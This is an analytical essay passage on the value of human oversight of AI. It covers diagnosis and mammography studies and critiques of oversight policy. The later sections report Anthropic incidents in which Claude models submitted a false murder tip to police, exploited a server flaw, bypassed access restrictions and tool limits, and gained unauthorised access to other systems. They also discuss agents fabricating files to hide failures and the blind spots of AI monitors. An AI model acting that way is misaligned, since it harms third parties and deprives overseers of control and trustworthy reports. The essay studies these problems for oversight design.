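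Within this average, adding the AI tended to improve on people's results when they were better than the AI at the task, but adding people tended to make the AI's results worse when the AI was better. One would expect people to worsen the results if less accurate reviewers spoil more outputs than they correct. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were more favourable in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

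An employer whose only aim is average accuracy should take this as a reason to let a clearly better AI work alone. But the employer has to measure both to know which is better, and the answer may change if the cases change. The experiments also mostly measured average performance on a set task. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a rare disaster would look like a failure by that measure, and an experiment in which the AI always works can't measure the value of having a person who can take over when it doesn't.

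In medicine, AI can now perform much better than people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which an AI system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

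A physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed would lower accuracy on the hard cases to 36%. But the AI was wrong on 17% of these cases, so a careful reviewer would have many errors to catch. If physicians wrongly overturned only 2% of the AI's correct diagnoses, they would improve accuracy by correcting 10% of its errors. If they wrongly overturned 15%, they would have to correct 73% of its errors to improve accuracy. So a physician can be much worse than the AI at diagnosis and still be a useful reviewer, but only if they rarely overturn its correct diagnoses.

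The figures compare the AI with physicians and do not measure how well physicians would review its work. Generalists would also normally refer many such cases to a specialist. In a simulation, someone has already turned the patient's case into questions and answers, whereas a doctor on a hospital ward may notice something that nobody has recorded. The AI cannot take that into account until someone enters it.

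A large trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden shows that people and AI can work well together. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the usual practice. In the other, an AI rated the risk of each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest mammograms, and one read the rest.

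Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The radiologists kept a substantive role because a person read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. The AI mainly decided where a second reader would help most. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. The trial is consistent with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that people usually do better with AI than without it. The trial doesn't show whether radiologists who read far fewer mammograms will still read them as well without AI in ten years.

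### Oversight that exists on paper

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, objects to rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that:

1. The policies rely on people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, so governments adopt systems that they should have rejected.
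4. When such a system causes harm, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch the error, and the agency and the developer escape it.

Gaube and colleagues similarly worry that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. For example, a benefits officer might have three minutes to review each decision to stop a payment, and no access to the data behind it. The officer's signature would reassure the public and the courts but protect very few claimants.

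The second step is too strong if it means that human review is useless. People miss many errors, but a reviewer who catches 40% of them can still prevent a lot of harm if the errors are serious and wrong overrides do little harm. The third step is plausible but hard to establish from the text of policies. A researcher could test it by describing the same flawed system to two groups of officials, including a human reviewer in only one of the descriptions, and comparing how many in each group would approve it.

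Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He does not conclude that governments should remove the reviewers and keep the algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency could no longer assume that its staff will catch mistakes, and people inside and outside the agency would need to understand the work well enough to question the evidence. The proposal therefore makes the ability to refuse a system more important, even as it casts doubt on case-by-case checking.

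### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the site's form as though it might have information about the case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

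Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it, including the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then report it. The police criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

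The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
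- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic found most of them by reviewing transcripts, the records of what Claude did in each session. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the review began in July. Anthropic looked for serious security incidents first and milder cases afterwards. That order made sense if the aim was to limit harm, but it probably lengthened the delay for the false tip.

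Lost skill is a poor explanation for what went wrong with the tip. Anyone who read the form before Claude submitted it could have seen that a test should not send invented evidence to the police. The process had no person or automatic check in place before the model acted on a real website. Recognising that a command exploits a flaw in a server takes more expertise, so skill may have mattered more in that case. The cases support checking consequential actions before they happen more than they support maintaining people's skills.

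They are also limited evidence about deployed AI, because they arose during evaluations and Anthropic's own use of Claude, not while customers were using it. Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of sessions in which Claude behaved this way. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate how often the model acts improperly or how many of those actions the company catches.

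Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring tools work reliably. Someone there recognised a problem with the whole arrangement and had the authority to stop it. Stopping the arrangement takes far fewer people than reading every transcript, and it prevents harm that reviewers of single actions would otherwise have to catch.

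### Will better alignment make human skill unnecessary?

One objection to investing in human skill is that developers will eventually align AI systems so well that nobody needs to watch them. Training does change how often models misbehave. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and is modifying Claude's training to make this less likely.

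Mitchell and colleagues reply that the objection relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The legal point is true but does not show that the oversight does any good. They also argue that no agent can be perfect, because agents serve different people whose needs conflict. This reply is better, because an agent that perfectly follows its employer's wishes may still harm a customer. Someone has to decide whose interests come first, and an institution that wants to make that decision itself needs people who understand what the agent is doing.

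Another reply is that much current training rewards models for winning people's approval, which could start the feedback loop described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore check users' approvals against independent measures of how well those users oversee the system.

The objection is strongest for catching errors. If alignment reduced an AI's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reviewer in the earlier example would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 33 times as much harm as a wrong override. Many everyday uses would fall below that threshold, and employers could reasonably stop reviewing them. But a well-aligned AI can still go offline, lack crucial information or receive the wrong instructions. An employer also needs evidence that the error rate is 0.1%, which requires someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

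Better tools, such as clearer explanations, reasoning traces and more detailed logs, can make a capable reviewer faster, and that alone may justify them, but an employer still has to supply the reviewer. A clearer log doesn't help someone who is too tired to read it or lacks the knowledge to understand it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with people who expect such tools to solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong and can lead people to trust a system too much.

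### Can AI monitors replace human reviewers?

AI monitors can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person about 90 working years, and no plausible effort to preserve human skill would make that feasible.

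Monitors can also act before harm is done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, for use in the company's tests. When a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets access to the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Fatigue does not affect the classifier after 50 prompts, the way it affected the testers who approved a planted dangerous command.

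But even a more capable monitor can only examine what it receives. Before its large search, Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then found a fourth incident from January. The instructions in these tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests.

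The later search was reassuring because it found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. However, it targeted incidents of that severity, and Anthropic disclosed the milder cases, including the false tip, a month later. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the October report. That test is necessary but weak, because the company already knew about those cases and the next failure may look different.

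Monitors also create new work for people, who have to handle the alerts. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of these but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. People then receive about 5,090 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them are real. The monitor has cut the number of actions to check by more than 99%, but people still spend nearly all their checking time on harmless actions, and attention tends to fade under those conditions. The difficult cases may also take more expertise than the routine ones the monitor has removed.

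The ten harmful actions the monitor missed never reach these people. To find them, the employer would have to give skilled reviewers a random sample of the actions the monitor had passed. In this example, one unflagged action in 100,000 is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Sampling therefore can't rule out rare failures. It works better for measuring common errors and for checking whether the monitor shares the agent's blind spots.

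An agent might also learn to hide its failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task concealed this by making up files or replacing a source they could not reach. They warn that an agent could hide its failures if it can predict what its overseer will not inspect. They suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw record of its actions, and occasionally giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it can't. An AI monitor could run both checks at scale, and people are probably easier to fool, so the risk of concealment is a reason to design monitors carefully rather than to prefer people.

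AI monitors could therefore take over most of the routine work of catching errors, and employers would need fewer but more expert reviewers. Monitors help much less with the other two jobs. If the monitor and the agent run on the same company's model, one outage may stop both, and somebody still has to read the urgent scans. An institution that relies on a supplier's AI to judge that supplier's other AI would also find it hard to know when to refuse an update or cancel the contract.
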